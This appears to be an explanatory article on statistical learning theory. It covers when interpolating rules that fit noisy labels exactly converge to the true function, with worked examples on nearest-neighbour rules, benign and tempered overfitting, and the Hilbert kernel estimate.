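# Why a model that fits noisy data exactly need not converge to the truth as the data grow

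## What is the model trying to recover, and what would it mean to converge to it?

In supervised learning, a computer uses examples to find a function that predicts a label from an input. Each example pairs an input, such as an email or a patient's measurements, with a label, which is a class or a number. Real labels contain errors, as when someone marks a legitimate email as spam or a thermometer reads half a degree high. A model interpolates when it reproduces every label in its training data exactly, including the errors.

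Statisticians long treated fitting noisy data exactly as a mistake. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes one textbook that rejected a procedure because it might interpolate, and another that expected a model with zero training error to "typically generalize poorly". But in experiments in the 2010s, very large neural networks fitted their training data perfectly and still predicted new examples well. Whether such a model also approaches the truth as the data grow is a harder question, and answering it requires defining the truth and what it means to approach it.

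### The set-up

The usual framework assumes an unknown probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The training sample consists of n independent draws from this distribution, and the new observations used to test the model come from the same distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains this framework for non-specialists. Its assumptions don't always hold. For instance, chemists choose by hand which compounds to test as drugs, so their data are not independent draws from any distribution.

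In regression, where labels are numbers, one writes

y = f∗(x) + ε

Here the true function f∗(x) is the average label at input x, and the label noise ε is the random part that the input does not determine, with mean zero and variance σ². In classification, the true function gives the most likely class at each input. In the simplest noise model, each label differs from that class with flip probability p below one half.

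Noise includes unavoidable uncertainty about the label as well as labelling mistakes. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. At 1.70 metres the probability of "male" might be 0.6, so even the best guess is wrong 40 percent of the time when every label is correct. Which kind of noise is present makes no difference to prediction, because both affect it only through the probability of each label at x.

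A loss function measures the error of a single prediction. Regression normally uses the squared error, (prediction − label)², and classification counts a misclassification as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a new observation. The true function has the lowest possible risk, called the Bayes risk, which is σ² in regression and p in classification with random flips. A model's excess risk is its risk minus the Bayes risk.

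For squared error, excess risk has a direct reading. Hansmann, Kohler and Walk (2018), in *On the strong universal consistency of local averaging regression estimates*, start from the identity

risk of f = Bayes risk + average over new inputs of (f(x) − f∗(x))²

The noise averages to zero at every input, so the cross term between noise and model error is zero, and the excess risk equals the mean squared distance between the model and the true function. In classification, a model that disagrees with the true function on a fraction c of inputs errs with probability 1 − p on those inputs and p on the rest, so its risk is p + (1 − 2p)c. Researchers call c the clean error, and it is zero exactly when the excess risk is zero.

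A learning rule is a procedure that turns a sample of any size into a model. The procedure can depend on the sample size n, for example by using a larger network for a larger sample. A rule is consistent if the excess risk of the models it produces goes to zero as n grows. A single fitted model has an excess risk, but it can't be consistent, because consistency describes how the rule behaves as n grows.

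### Four data points

Let the true function be f∗(x) = 2x, and let the noise be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that σ² = 1. At the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the true values are 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the noise is +1, −1, −1 and +1, the labels are 3, 3, 5 and 9.

The true function misses each of these labels by 1, so its training error is 1. An interpolator predicts 3, 3, 5 and 9 and has a training error of 0. A model can reach zero only by copying the noise, so knowing f∗ exactly would not be enough. At any sample size, a model with zero training error differs from the true function by exactly the noise at every training input. The training error of the true function settles near σ² as n grows.

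If we draw fresh labels at the same four inputs, the new label at x = 1 is 1 or 3. The true function predicts 2, so its squared error is 1 either way. The interpolator predicts 3, so its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. The other three inputs give the same result. A notebook page, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), does the general calculation, gets 2σ² for every interpolator, and warns that this figure cannot distinguish a good interpolator from a bad one. All interpolators make the same predictions at the training inputs but differ between them, where new inputs usually fall.

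At x = 2.5, for example, the true value is 5. Joining the four points with straight segments gives 4. The polynomial of degree three or less through the points is the parabola x² − 3x + 5, which gives 3.75. A function that follows 2x everywhere except for a thin spike at each training input gives 5. All three functions have zero training error.

Trained models show the same spread. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) fitted five learning rules to 4,096 examples of an artificial classification task with a Bayes risk of 0.15. One feature carried all the information about the label and sixteen others were irrelevant. Every rule had a training error of 0.001. The excess risk was 0.001 for a rule that Nikolaou designed for the purpose, 0.005 for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), 0.064 for gradient boosting and 0.131 for a single full-depth decision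 tree. Total error across these four therefore ranged from about 15 to 28 percent. Nikolaou measured the rules at only one sample size, so the results do not establish what error any of the five would approach with unlimited data.

The generalization gap is the error on new observations minus the error on the training data. An interpolator has zero training error, so its gap equals its risk and cannot fall below the Bayes risk. Even if the interpolator converges to the truth as the data grow, its gap tends to σ², not zero.

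### Three candidates for "the truth"

The true function is the most modest target, since it holds a single number or class for each input.

The full distribution of labels at each input is a larger target than the most likely label. In Nikolaou's task, the informative feature takes the values 0 to 7, the correct class depends on whether it is at least 4, and the label flips with probability 0.2 at even values and 0.1 at odd ones. To misclassify as rarely as possible, a model needs only one bit of information: whether the feature is at least 4. The log-loss instead scores the probability that a model assigned to the label that occurred. Under that loss the best prediction is the class probability itself, which takes four values here (0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9) and so requires two bits. A classifier can therefore have zero excess risk for misclassification and contain no information about even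 values being twice as noisy as odd ones.

Regression has the same split between the distribution of the label at each input and the optimal prediction computed from it. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately and allows the noise variance to differ between inputs. Two processes with the same average label at each input but different scatter around it have the same true function.

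The process that produced the data also includes how often each input occurs and the mechanism behind the labels. Even knowing all the label probabilities would not identify that mechanism. In the height example, a 40 percent chance of a surprising label could come from careless clerks or from real overlap between the groups.

Consistency, as defined above, concerns only the first target. What remains unrecovered once the predictions have converged is a separate matter.

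### On average, or everywhere

Excess risk is an average over new inputs, so it can go to zero while some errors stay large. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a function equals f∗ except within a distance 1/n² of each training input, where it equals f∗ plus that sample's noise. This function fits every sample exactly. It differs from f∗ on at most a fraction 2/n of the inputs, so its expected excess risk is at most 2σ²/n, or 0.002 for a thousand samples when σ² = 1. It therefore converges to f∗ on average as n grows. The example only shows what the definition of convergence allows, since no learning rule could build this function without already having f∗.

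No model that fits noisy labels exactly can converge to the true function everywhere at once. At each training input, its error equals the noise in that label, so the worst error over all inputs does not shrink as the data grow.

Pointwise consistency lies between the two. It means that the prediction at an input picked in advance approaches the true value as the data grow. The spiky function has this property in the sense that the chance of the chosen input falling inside a spike is at most about 2/n. *Distribution-Free Pointwise Consistency of Kernel Regression Estimate* (Greblicki, Krzyzak and Pawlak, 1984) proves pointwise consistency for a rule that averages nearby labels, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Such rules smooth the noise and do not interpolate.

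Hansmann and colleagues call a rule weakly consistent when the excess risk, also averaged over training samples, goes to zero, and strongly consistent when the excess risk without that averaging goes to zero along almost every individual sequence of data. They add "universally" when this holds for every distribution whose labels have a finite mean square. Many results on interpolators hold only for particular distributions.

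### Benign, tempered, catastrophic

When an interpolating rule is not consistent, the size of its remaining error still matters. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts rules by the limit of their risk. Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to the Bayes risk, which for an interpolator means it is consistent. It is tempered if the risk tends to a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if the risk goes to infinity or, in classification, to the level of random guessing.

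Mallinar and colleagues illustrate three kinds of overfitting with examples that match the three curves through the four points. Straight segments give tempered overfitting, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are samples gives catastrophic overfitting, and a suitable weighted average of the labels, which has a sharp spike at each training input, gives benign overfitting. They describe the benign case as fitting the true function globally and the noise only locally.

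The width of the spikes determines which of the first two regimes applies. Suppose the spikes of the imaginary function extend 1/(10n) to either side of each training input instead of 1/n². As n grows, the spikes become more numerous but narrower, and the two effects cancel, so they cover about 18 percent of the inputs at every large n. The excess risk therefore stays near 0.18σ². This is small when there is little noise, but more data will not reduce it.

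The definition of catastrophic overfitting has since changed. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, pointed out that under the 2022 definition even the null predictor, which outputs zero for every input, can count as tempered, because its risk is finite. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, therefore consider how the limit depends on the noise level p. They call overfitting tempered if some upper bound on the limiting clean error falls to zero as p does, and catastrophic if, for at least one reasonably regular problem, the clean error stays above a constant that does not depend on p. A rule that misclassifies 20 percent of inputs in the limit, even when only one label in a thousand is wrong, is tempered under the older definition and catastrophic under the newer one.

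From here on, catastrophic overfitting has its newer sense, for regression as well, in which the excess risk stays large or diverges however slight the noise. Karhadkar and colleagues use the broader term "harmful" for any interpolator whose excess risk stays above a positive constant, which includes both tempered and catastrophic cases.

### Two ways for a sample to grow

All of these definitions involve a limit as n goes to infinity, and researchers take that limit in two ways. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 patient records with 500 measurements each. In the fixed-dimension limit, the number of records grows to a million, then a hundred million, but each record still has 500 measurements. In the growing-dimension limit, the number of measurements grows too. If it grows in proportion to the number of records, a million records would have 50,000 measurements each.

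Mallinar and colleagues regard a fixed number of inputs as the realistic case, since a given task has a given set of inputs. Medvedev and colleagues give reasons for letting the number grow with the data: people with more data tend to use more features, and very large problems usually have more samples and more features. A linear model with 500 features cannot exactly fit 10,000 noisy labels, so studying interpolation in ordinary linear regression requires letting the number of features grow with the number of samples or assuming infinitely many features from the start.

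If the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, the training inputs crowd together until every new input has very close neighbours with noisy labels. If the number of features grows fast enough with the data, the inputs stay far apart, and a model can fit each wrong label without disturbing its predictions elsewhere.

Fixed and growing dimension also differ in what converges. In fixed dimension there is one true function, and the model either approaches it or does not. In growing dimension the true function changes as the number of measurements per record rises, say from 500 to 50,000, so "consistent" means that the excess risk approaches zero along a sequence of different problems. This does not imply that the excess risk would approach zero on any one of those problems as records accumulate.

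Whether the number of features stays fixed or grows with the sample size can change the result for the same kind of model. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) proved that overfitting in small neural networks with one hidden layer is tempered when the input is a single number, and generally benign when the number of features grows as a polynomial in the sample size, n. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, the benign result requires roughly n² log n features, which for 10,000 records is about 900 million measurements per patient, ignoring constants. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers a common class of kernel methods, which predict by a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. It proves that when the number of features is fixed, the interpolating version does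 not converge to the true function, however one tunes the width of the similarity function.

A real data set has one sample size and one number of features, so neither limit describes it exactly. The first limit better describes a hospital that can add patients but not features.

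## Why does more data not average the noise away?

Averaging reduces noise when many labels measure the same quantity. Suppose a data set has a million noisy labels but only ten different inputs, with 100,000 labels at each. If the noise has variance σ², the mean of the labels at one input has an expected squared error of σ²/100,000, so the ten means make an accurate model. But no model can fit all the labels exactly, because the labels at each input differ and a function has only one value there.

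Fitting noisy labels exactly is possible only when inputs almost never repeat, as with photographs or patient records of 500 measurements. A million labels are then single measurements of a million different quantities. A model can still average out the noise by combining the labels of nearby inputs, assuming the true function has almost the same value at each. But at each training input, a model that fits the data exactly has to reproduce that input's own label, whatever the neighbouring labels are.

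The mean of all the noise terms goes to zero as the sample grows, but this doesn't help an interpolator, because excess risk squares the error at each input before averaging. A prediction that is one unit too high at one input therefore does not cancel one that is one unit too low at another.

### Smaller patches, but more of them

The simplest interpolator is the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the closest training input. It fits the training data exactly because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. Each training input has a cell containing all the inputs closer to it than to any other training input. The n cells cover the whole input space, so the average probability that a new input lands in a given cell is 1/n.

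If labels flip with probability p, about pn of the n cells have a wrong label. Together they cover about pn × 1/n = p of the inputs, whatever the value of n. With p = 0.1 and 100 samples, ten wrong labels each spoil about 1 percent of the inputs. With a million samples, 100,000 wrong labels each spoil about a millionth of the inputs. The total is about 10 percent in both cases.

The number of features does not affect this sum. It changes how wide the cells are, but the probabilities of the n cells still add up to one.

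In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) call the misclassified region around a wrongly labelled training example its "basin of attraction". Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the basin is the whole cell. Other interpolating rules can have much smaller basins, like the thin spikes described earlier, and some converge because their basins shrink faster than 1/n.

### The limits of the nearest-neighbour rule

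In regression, let x be a new input and x′ its nearest training input, with noise ε in the new label and ε′ in the training label. The rule predicts f∗(x′) + ε′, so its error on the new label is

[f∗(x) − f∗(x′)] + ε − ε′

More data shrinks the term in brackets. If a random input falls within some small distance of x with probability 0.001, the chance that all n training inputs fall outside that distance is 0.999 to the power n, which is 37 percent for a thousand samples and 0.005 percent for ten thousand. The nearest neighbour therefore gets closer to x as n grows. If the true function is continuous, the term in brackets goes to zero, so the rule would be consistent without noise.

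The two noise terms remain. They are independent, so the expected square of their difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ², however large the sample. The Bayes risk is σ², so the excess risk is also σ².

The error can be close to this limit even with a modest sample. Suppose f∗(x) = 2x, σ² = 1, and there are a thousand training inputs evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Any test point in that range is within about 0.0005 of a training input, so the bracket contributes at most about a millionth to the squared error, while the copied noise contributes 1. More data would reduce only the bracket's contribution.

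In classification, the prediction disagrees with the new label when either the neighbour's label or the new one has flipped, but not both. The limiting error is therefore 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 this is 0.18, against a Bayes risk of 0.10. The gap, p(1 − 2p), is largest at p = 0.25, where the rule is wrong on 37.5 percent of new observations and the true function on 25 percent. At p = 0.5 the gap is zero, because the labels are then pure noise and no predictor does better than chance.

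In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the general result that the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most twice the Bayes risk. When the noise varies between inputs, the limit is the average of 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), where p(x) is the flip probability at x. If half the inputs have noise-free labels and the other half have a flip probability of 0.2, the Bayes risk is again 0.10, but the limit is 0.16. For a given Bayes risk R, the limit is highest, at 2R(1 − R), when the flip probability is the same for every input.

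Cover and Hart assumed some conditions on the distribution of the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs that the same limit holds for every distribution, one of them due to Charles Stone. An irregular true function can slow convergence to the limit but cannot change it.

The factor of two matters little when the noise is slight. With 1 percent of labels flipped, the rule ends up with 1.98 percent error, and the excess error falls to zero as the noise does. Barzilai and colleagues therefore cite the rule as a classical example of tempered overfitting. The theorem gives the exact limit, not just an upper bound, so it also proves that the rule is inconsistent for any flip probability strictly between 0 and one half.

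### Joining the points with straight lines

A rule that combines two labels does somewhat better. With a single input feature, a model can join neighbouring training points with straight segments. Suppose a new input lies a fraction t of the way from its left neighbour to its right one. The prediction is (1 − t) times the left label plus t times the right label, so the variance of the noise in it is

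((1 − t)² + t²) σ²

This is σ² at either end of the segment and σ²/2 in the middle. A new input is equally likely to fall anywhere in a narrow gap between two training inputs, and the averages of t² and (1 − t)² over the gap are both 1/3. As the gaps shrink, the excess risk therefore tends to 2σ²/3, and the total risk to 5σ²/3. More data brings the two neighbours closer, but each prediction still averages only two noisy labels.

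With d features, the segment becomes a simplex (a triangle for two features, a tetrahedron for three), and the prediction is a weighted average of the d + 1 labels at its corners. Belkin and colleagues proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a suitable region and a smooth true function, the limiting excess risk is at most 2σ²/(d + 2). This bound is again two thirds of σ² for one feature, a sixth for ten, and about 2 percent for a hundred. They call this a "blessing of dimensionality", but the bound applies only in the limit of unlimited data. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks like n to the power −1/d, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many samples with ten features and about 10³⁰ times as many with a hundred.

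For classification with one feature, the second label does not help. Suppose the classes are coded as 0 and 1, and the model predicts class 1 wherever the line is above one half. Between a 0 and a 1, the line crosses one half at the midpoint, so every new input receives the class of its nearer neighbour. The two rules are therefore equivalent, as Belkin notes, and the limiting error at p = 0.1 is again 0.18. With more features, the rules differ. If one corner of a simplex has a wrong label and all the others are right, the interpolated surface misclassifies a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the simplex, which is about a thousandth for ten features, while the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies roughly a tenth.

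Averaging many models doesn't necessarily remove the noise either. Belkin and colleagues describe a one-feature random forest in which each tree fits the data exactly and jumps from one label to the next at a random place between neighbouring training inputs. The average of infinitely many such trees is a straight line between each pair of neighbouring data points. A single tree copies one noisy label at each new input, so its excess risk tends to the noise variance, σ². Averaging infinitely many trees reduces this to 2σ²/3. Averaging can't lower it further, because it removes only the randomness in where the trees jump, and they all fit the same noisy labels.

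### Averaging over more neighbours

The rules above all predict a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that depend on the new input and add up to one. If the noise terms are independent, the noise in the prediction has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This variance is σ² when a single label has weight 1, and σ²/k when k labels each have weight 1/k. The noise vanishes only if the weight spreads over more and more labels.

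The k-nearest-neighbour rule averages noise directly by predicting the mean label of the k closest training inputs. For a fixed k, its risk in regression tends to (1 + 1/k)σ². In classification, it takes a majority vote. With k = 3 and a flip probability of p = 0.1, the vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, when at least two of the three labels have flipped. The limiting error is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.028 = 0.122.

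Any fixed k leaves some noise, so a consistent rule has to increase k with the sample size. The neighbours must also stay close to the new input, which requires k/n to go to zero. Suppose the rule always averages the nearest tenth of the sample, the true function is 2x, and the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the neighbours extend to 0.1, and the prediction tends to 0.1 instead of 0, however many samples there are. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions. With 10,000 samples, k is 100, the noise term is 0.01σ², and the neighbours are 1 percent of the sample. With a million, k is 1,000, the noise term is 0.001σ², and the neighbours are 0.1 percent of the sample.

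Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) point out in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* that a nearest-neighbour rule whose k grows with n no longer interpolates. Its prediction at a training input gives that input's own label a weight of only 1/k. In the earlier example, with labels 3, 3, 5 and 9 at inputs 1 to 4, the three-neighbour rule predicts 3.67 at x = 2, where the label is 3 and the true value is 4. On large samples the rule's training error is about (1 − 1/k)σ², which rises towards σ², the training error of the true function, as k grows.

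| Rule | Fits every label exactly | Limiting excess risk in regression | Limiting error in classification, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | yes | σ² | 0.18 |
| Straight lines, one feature | yes | 0.67σ² | 0.18 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | no | 0.33σ² | 0.122 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | no | 0.20σ² | 0.107 |
| k nearest neighbours, k growing and k/n going to zero | no | 0 | 0.10 |

### How far the training error flatters a model

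*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* sets out the classical formula for how much a rule gains on its training data by following the noise. Keep the training inputs where they are and draw a fresh label at each one. Let D be the difference between the prediction and the true value at a training input. The squared error on the old label is (ε − D)², and on the fresh label, with new noise ε′, it is (ε′ − D)². Multiplying out gives the cross terms −2εD and −2ε′D. The fresh noise had no influence on the fit, so its cross term averages to zero. The old noise did influence the fit, and its cross term averages to −2 times the covariance between the noise and the prediction. Averaging over the n training inputs gives

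expected error on fresh labels − expected training error = (2/n) × the sum over i of Cov(εᵢ, f̂(xᵢ))

where f̂(xᵢ) is the prediction at the i-th training input. The difference is known as the optimism of the training error. The covariance measures how closely a prediction follows the noise in its own label. If the rule is a weighted average, it equals σ² times the weight on that label, so the k-nearest-neighbour rule has an optimism of 2σ²/k. Ordinary linear regression with d coefficients has 2σ²d/n, which is 0.1σ² for 10,000 patients and 500 measurements.

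For any interpolator, each covariance is σ², so the optimism is 2σ². The training error is zero, so the expected error on fresh labels is also 2σ², as in the four-point example.

### Old inputs and new ones

The formula describes a fixed design, in which the test inputs are the same as the training inputs and only the labels are new. An agricultural trial that repeats the same fertilizer doses every year is an example. In a random design, both the inputs and the labels are new. Curth (2024) argues in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that much of the textbook suspicion of interpolation comes from the fixed design. The suspicion is justified in that setting, since every interpolator has twice the Bayes risk whenever there is noise.

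When the features are continuous, new inputs almost always fall between the old ones, where interpolators differ. If straight lines connect the training points, the expected squared error is 2σ² at each training input and 1.5σ² halfway between two neighbours. The nearest-neighbour rule has an error close to 2σ² everywhere. A function that equals f∗ except for very thin spikes at the training inputs has an error of σ² almost everywhere. In a fixed design, where error is measured only at the training inputs, all three have the same expected error.

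Curth's simulation of linear regression shows the same thing for a growing model. With 100 training examples and σ = 1/2, Curth fitted regressions on more and more features, of which only the first 50 affected the label. Once the number of features passed 100, the model fitted every label exactly, and the error on fresh labels at the training inputs stayed at 2σ² = 0.5. The error at new inputs kept changing and fell again as Curth added more irrelevant features.

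An interpolator can also do worse at new inputs because a second source of error appears there. At its own training inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule is right on average, since the noise has mean zero. At a new input, it is also wrong by the difference between the true function's values at that input and at its neighbour. Curth measured this error in a simulation with 100 training examples and five features, where the nearest neighbour is often far away and averaging several surrounding examples can match the new input better than any single one. Raising the number of neighbours, k, from 1 to 10 reduced both this mismatch and the noise. An intermediate k predicted best even when the labels had no noise, so noise is only part of the reason the nearest-neighbour rule does badly on a sample that small.

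Curth reports that random forests that fit their training data exactly act like the nearest-neighbour rule at the training inputs, but can average over several neighbours at new ones. This averaging reduces the noise in predictions at new inputs, but whether it removes the noise entirely as the data grow depends on whether the number of labels averaged also keeps growing.

The fixed-design result still applies when a model is evaluated at inputs it was trained on. Curth's examples include data that record a continuous characteristic as one of two categories, so that many people share the same recorded input. In causal inference, analysts often train a model to estimate an intermediate quantity and then evaluate it on the same records. An interpolator would reproduce the noise in each record's label, and analysts avoid this by training on one part of the sample and evaluating on the other.

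## Can any rule that fits the noise exactly still converge?

Yes, because new inputs almost never coincide with training inputs. A rule can put all its weight on one label at each training input, as an exact fit requires, and still spread its weight over more and more labels at new inputs, as convergence requires. Statisticians have known such a rule since 1998, and it is simple enough to work out by hand.

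### Weighting labels by distance

The rule predicts a weighted average of all the training labels. The weight of each label is one over its distance from the new input, raised to a power β:

f̂(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^β

As x approaches a training input, the weight on that input's label goes to infinity, so the prediction approaches that label. The rule therefore fits every label exactly.

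The four points from earlier have labels 3, 3, 5 and 9 at the inputs 1 to 4. With β = 1, their weights at x = 2.5 are 0.67, 2, 2 and 0.67, because the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The prediction is 4.5, and the true value is 5. At x = 2.01, the label at x = 2 has a weight of 100, and the other three weights total about 2.5. The prediction is 3.05, close to the noisy label 3 and far from the true value of 4.02.

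Donald Shepard published the method in 1968 as a way to reconstruct a smooth surface from scattered measurements. It belongs to a family of weighted averages that Nadaraya and Watson introduced independently in 1964, and it is called the Hilbert kernel estimate when β equals the number of features, d. In *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate* (1998), Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak proved that this estimate is weakly consistent whenever the inputs have a probability density and the labels stay within a fixed range, even if the true function is not smooth. The estimate has no parameters to tune.

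### Why the exponent has to equal the number of features

The number of training inputs within a small distance r of x grows like r^d. The i-th nearest neighbour is therefore at a distance proportional to i^(1/d), and its weight is proportional to i^(−β/d). Its share of the total weight is i^(−β/d) divided by the sum of j^(−β/d) for j from 1 to n.

With β = d the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, like the logarithm of n, so any one neighbour's share of the weight goes to zero, but very slowly. For a thousand samples the sum is 7.49 and the nearest neighbour has 13.4 percent of the weight. For a million samples the sum is 14.39 and its share is still 6.9 percent.

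The k-nearest-neighbour rule converges when k grows and k/n shrinks. The matching conditions here are that the nearest neighbour's share goes to zero and that nearly all the weight stays on a small fraction of the sample close to x. The same idealised calculation gives both shares for three exponents:

| β/d | Nearest neighbour's share, n = 1,000 | Nearest neighbour's share, n = 1,000,000 | Share of the nearest 1% of the sample, n = 1,000 | Share of the nearest 1% of the sample, n = 1,000,000 |
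|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 6.9% | 39% | 68% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 94% | 99.99% |

When β is twice d, the nearest label has 61 percent of the weight at every sample size, so its noise stays in the prediction. When β is half of d, the farthest 99 percent of the sample has 90 percent of the weight, so the prediction depends mostly on labels far from the point being predicted. Both shares shrink toward zero as the sample grows only when β = d.

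### How slowly the rule converges

The table places every neighbour at its typical distance. Actual distances vary, and this matters because the weight has no upper limit near a training input. In 2021 Mitra and Sire, in *Parameter-free Statistically Consistent Interpolation*, worked out the exact speed for β = d. Where the density of the inputs is positive and the functions involved are continuous, the excess risk approaches

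σ² / ln n

for any number of features. This is about 0.14σ² for a thousand samples and 0.07σ² for a million, ignoring lower-order terms. Halving it means squaring the sample size, and getting down to 0.01σ² would take about 10⁴³ samples. Averaging the √n nearest labels has a noise term of 0.001σ² with a million. Mitra and Sire's *AI without networks*, a 2023 revision of the same paper, puts the effective number of labels behind each prediction at ln n, which is about 7 for a thousand samples and 14 for a million.

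The idealised weights suggest a smaller noise term, 0.008σ² at a million samples. Most of the difference comes from the few new inputs that land very close to a training input. Mitra and Sire found that a label's average weight at a distance r from its own input is 1/(1 + Z), where Z is ln n times the expected number of training inputs within r. The weight falls to one half where the surrounding ball has a probability of 1/(n ln n). Each label therefore has a spike around its input that is smaller than its nearest-neighbour cell by a factor of ln n. The n spikes cover about 1/ln n of the inputs, or 7 percent for a million samples. This share keeps shrinking as n grows, so the rule converges, but slowly.

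Devroye and colleagues also proved that the rule is not strongly consistent. A heuristic argument by Mitra and Sire explains why. The chance that the newest of n samples has more than half the weight at a given input is about 1/(n ln n), and the sum of these chances over all n is infinite. By this estimate, the expected number of such events as the sample grows from n to n² is about 0.7, whatever n is. So at any input chosen in advance, samples with noisy labels will keep landing close enough to spoil the prediction, though at ever longer intervals. At any one sample size this affects few inputs, so the average error still goes to zero.

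An ensemble can also fit every noisy label and still converge, if its members have suitable weights. The one-feature random forest described earlier does not converge, however many trees it averages. But *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) extends the inverse-distance rule to curved spaces and proves that on a sphere the extended rule equals a weighted ensemble of infinitely many members, each of which divides the sphere into random regions.

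### Exponents above and below d

Barzilai and colleagues settled what happens at other exponents in classification, where the rule predicts the class with the larger total weight. Their results concern the limit of the clean error when labels flip with probability p.

When β > d, the limiting clean error is between C₁pᶜ and C₂ · p · (log 1/p)^(1/(1 − d/β)), where the constants C₁, C₂ and c depend only on β/d. The upper bound falls to zero with the noise, so overfitting is tempered. The lower bound is positive for every reasonably regular true function, which rules out consistency. For β = 2d, the lower bound is proportional to p⁴ and the upper bound to p(log 1/p)². These bounds are too far apart to estimate the error well. At p = 0.01, leaving out the constants, they are 0.00000001 and 0.21.

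The proof uses the fact that the weights i^(−β/d) have a finite sum when β is larger than d. There is therefore some fixed k such that, whenever the k nearest labels agree, they outweigh all the others and the prediction equals their common label. A wrong prediction requires at least one flipped label among these k, which has a probability of at most kp. If all k labels are flipped, which has a probability of pᵏ, the prediction is wrong. The actual upper bound also contains a logarithm because the distances are random.

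When β is below d, overfitting is catastrophic for some true functions. Barzilai and colleagues constructed an example in which a ring of one class surrounds a small cluster of the other. In their one-feature version, 10 percent of the inputs lie between 0 and 1/4 and are negative, and 90 percent lie between 3/4 and 1 and are positive. Suppose β = 0.5 and a new input falls at 1/8, in the middle of the negative group. A negative training input has an average weight of 5.66 there, and a positive one has 1.16. But there are nine times as many positive inputs, so the positive class has the larger total weight per sample, 1.04 against 0.57.

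The rule therefore predicts the wrong class, and more data can't help because both totals grow in proportion to n. Label noise doesn't change this, since it shrinks both totals by the same factor. The rule makes the same error throughout the negative group, so the clean error is 10 percent even when no label is wrong. At β = 1 the total for the nearby class grows like n log n instead of n, so it eventually exceeds the total for the distant class.

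Barzilai and colleagues ran this example with 2,000 samples. Below β = 1, the clean error quickly reached 0.1 at every noise level. Above β = 1, it rose gradually, by an amount that depended on the noise. In a second experiment, the inputs lay on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface, not 3. In practice, nobody knows the effective dimension of a data set exactly. Barzilai and colleagues advise choosing an exponent that is too large rather than too small, because one that is too large leads only to a tempered error.

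### Ignoring distant labels

An exponent below d fails because distant labels have too much total weight. If the rule ignores them, small exponents become the better choice. In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, Belkin and colleagues gave each label within a radius h the weight 1/distanceᵃ, with a less than d/2, and ignored the rest. The radius shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the number of labels inside it keeps rising.

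The condition on a keeps the squared weights, which determine the noise, finite on average. Suppose there are four features, a = 1, and k training inputs spread evenly within the radius. For large k, the noise in the prediction has a variance of about 1.125σ²/k, so fitting the data exactly adds one eighth to the σ²/k variance of a plain average of the same labels. The spikes are far narrower than under the Hilbert rule. With k = 100, the region where one label outweighs the other 99 together covers less than a millionth of the inputs.

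Belkin and colleagues proved that the excess risk of this rule is at most a constant times

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where s measures the smoothness of the true function. At s = 1, the function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. No rule of any kind can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of a given smoothness, so interpolation costs at most a constant factor. With one feature and s = 1, halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many samples. With ten features it takes 64 times as many, as it does for the best rules that smooth the noise.

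The theorem requires conditions that the 1998 result does not. The smoothness s can be at most 2, and the density of the inputs must lie between two positive constants wherever inputs occur. For s above 1, the density must also be smooth. The radius that achieves the rate is n^(−1/(2s + d)), which depends on s, and s is usually unknown. The Hilbert rule does not require choosing a radius, but it converges much more slowly when there are few features.

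In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin and colleagues obtained the same rate for inputs spread evenly over a region, using a similar rule that weights the k nearest neighbours instead of all points within a radius. Both rules are local, with weights chosen to fit the data exactly and still converge. A kernel method or neural network gets its fit by solving an equation or minimising a loss, so these theorems do not establish whether it has spikes of the right width.

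### Errors that remain at every sample size

These rules converge on average over new inputs. Because they give nearby labels unbounded weight, they are still wrong at every mislabelled training input and in a small region around it.

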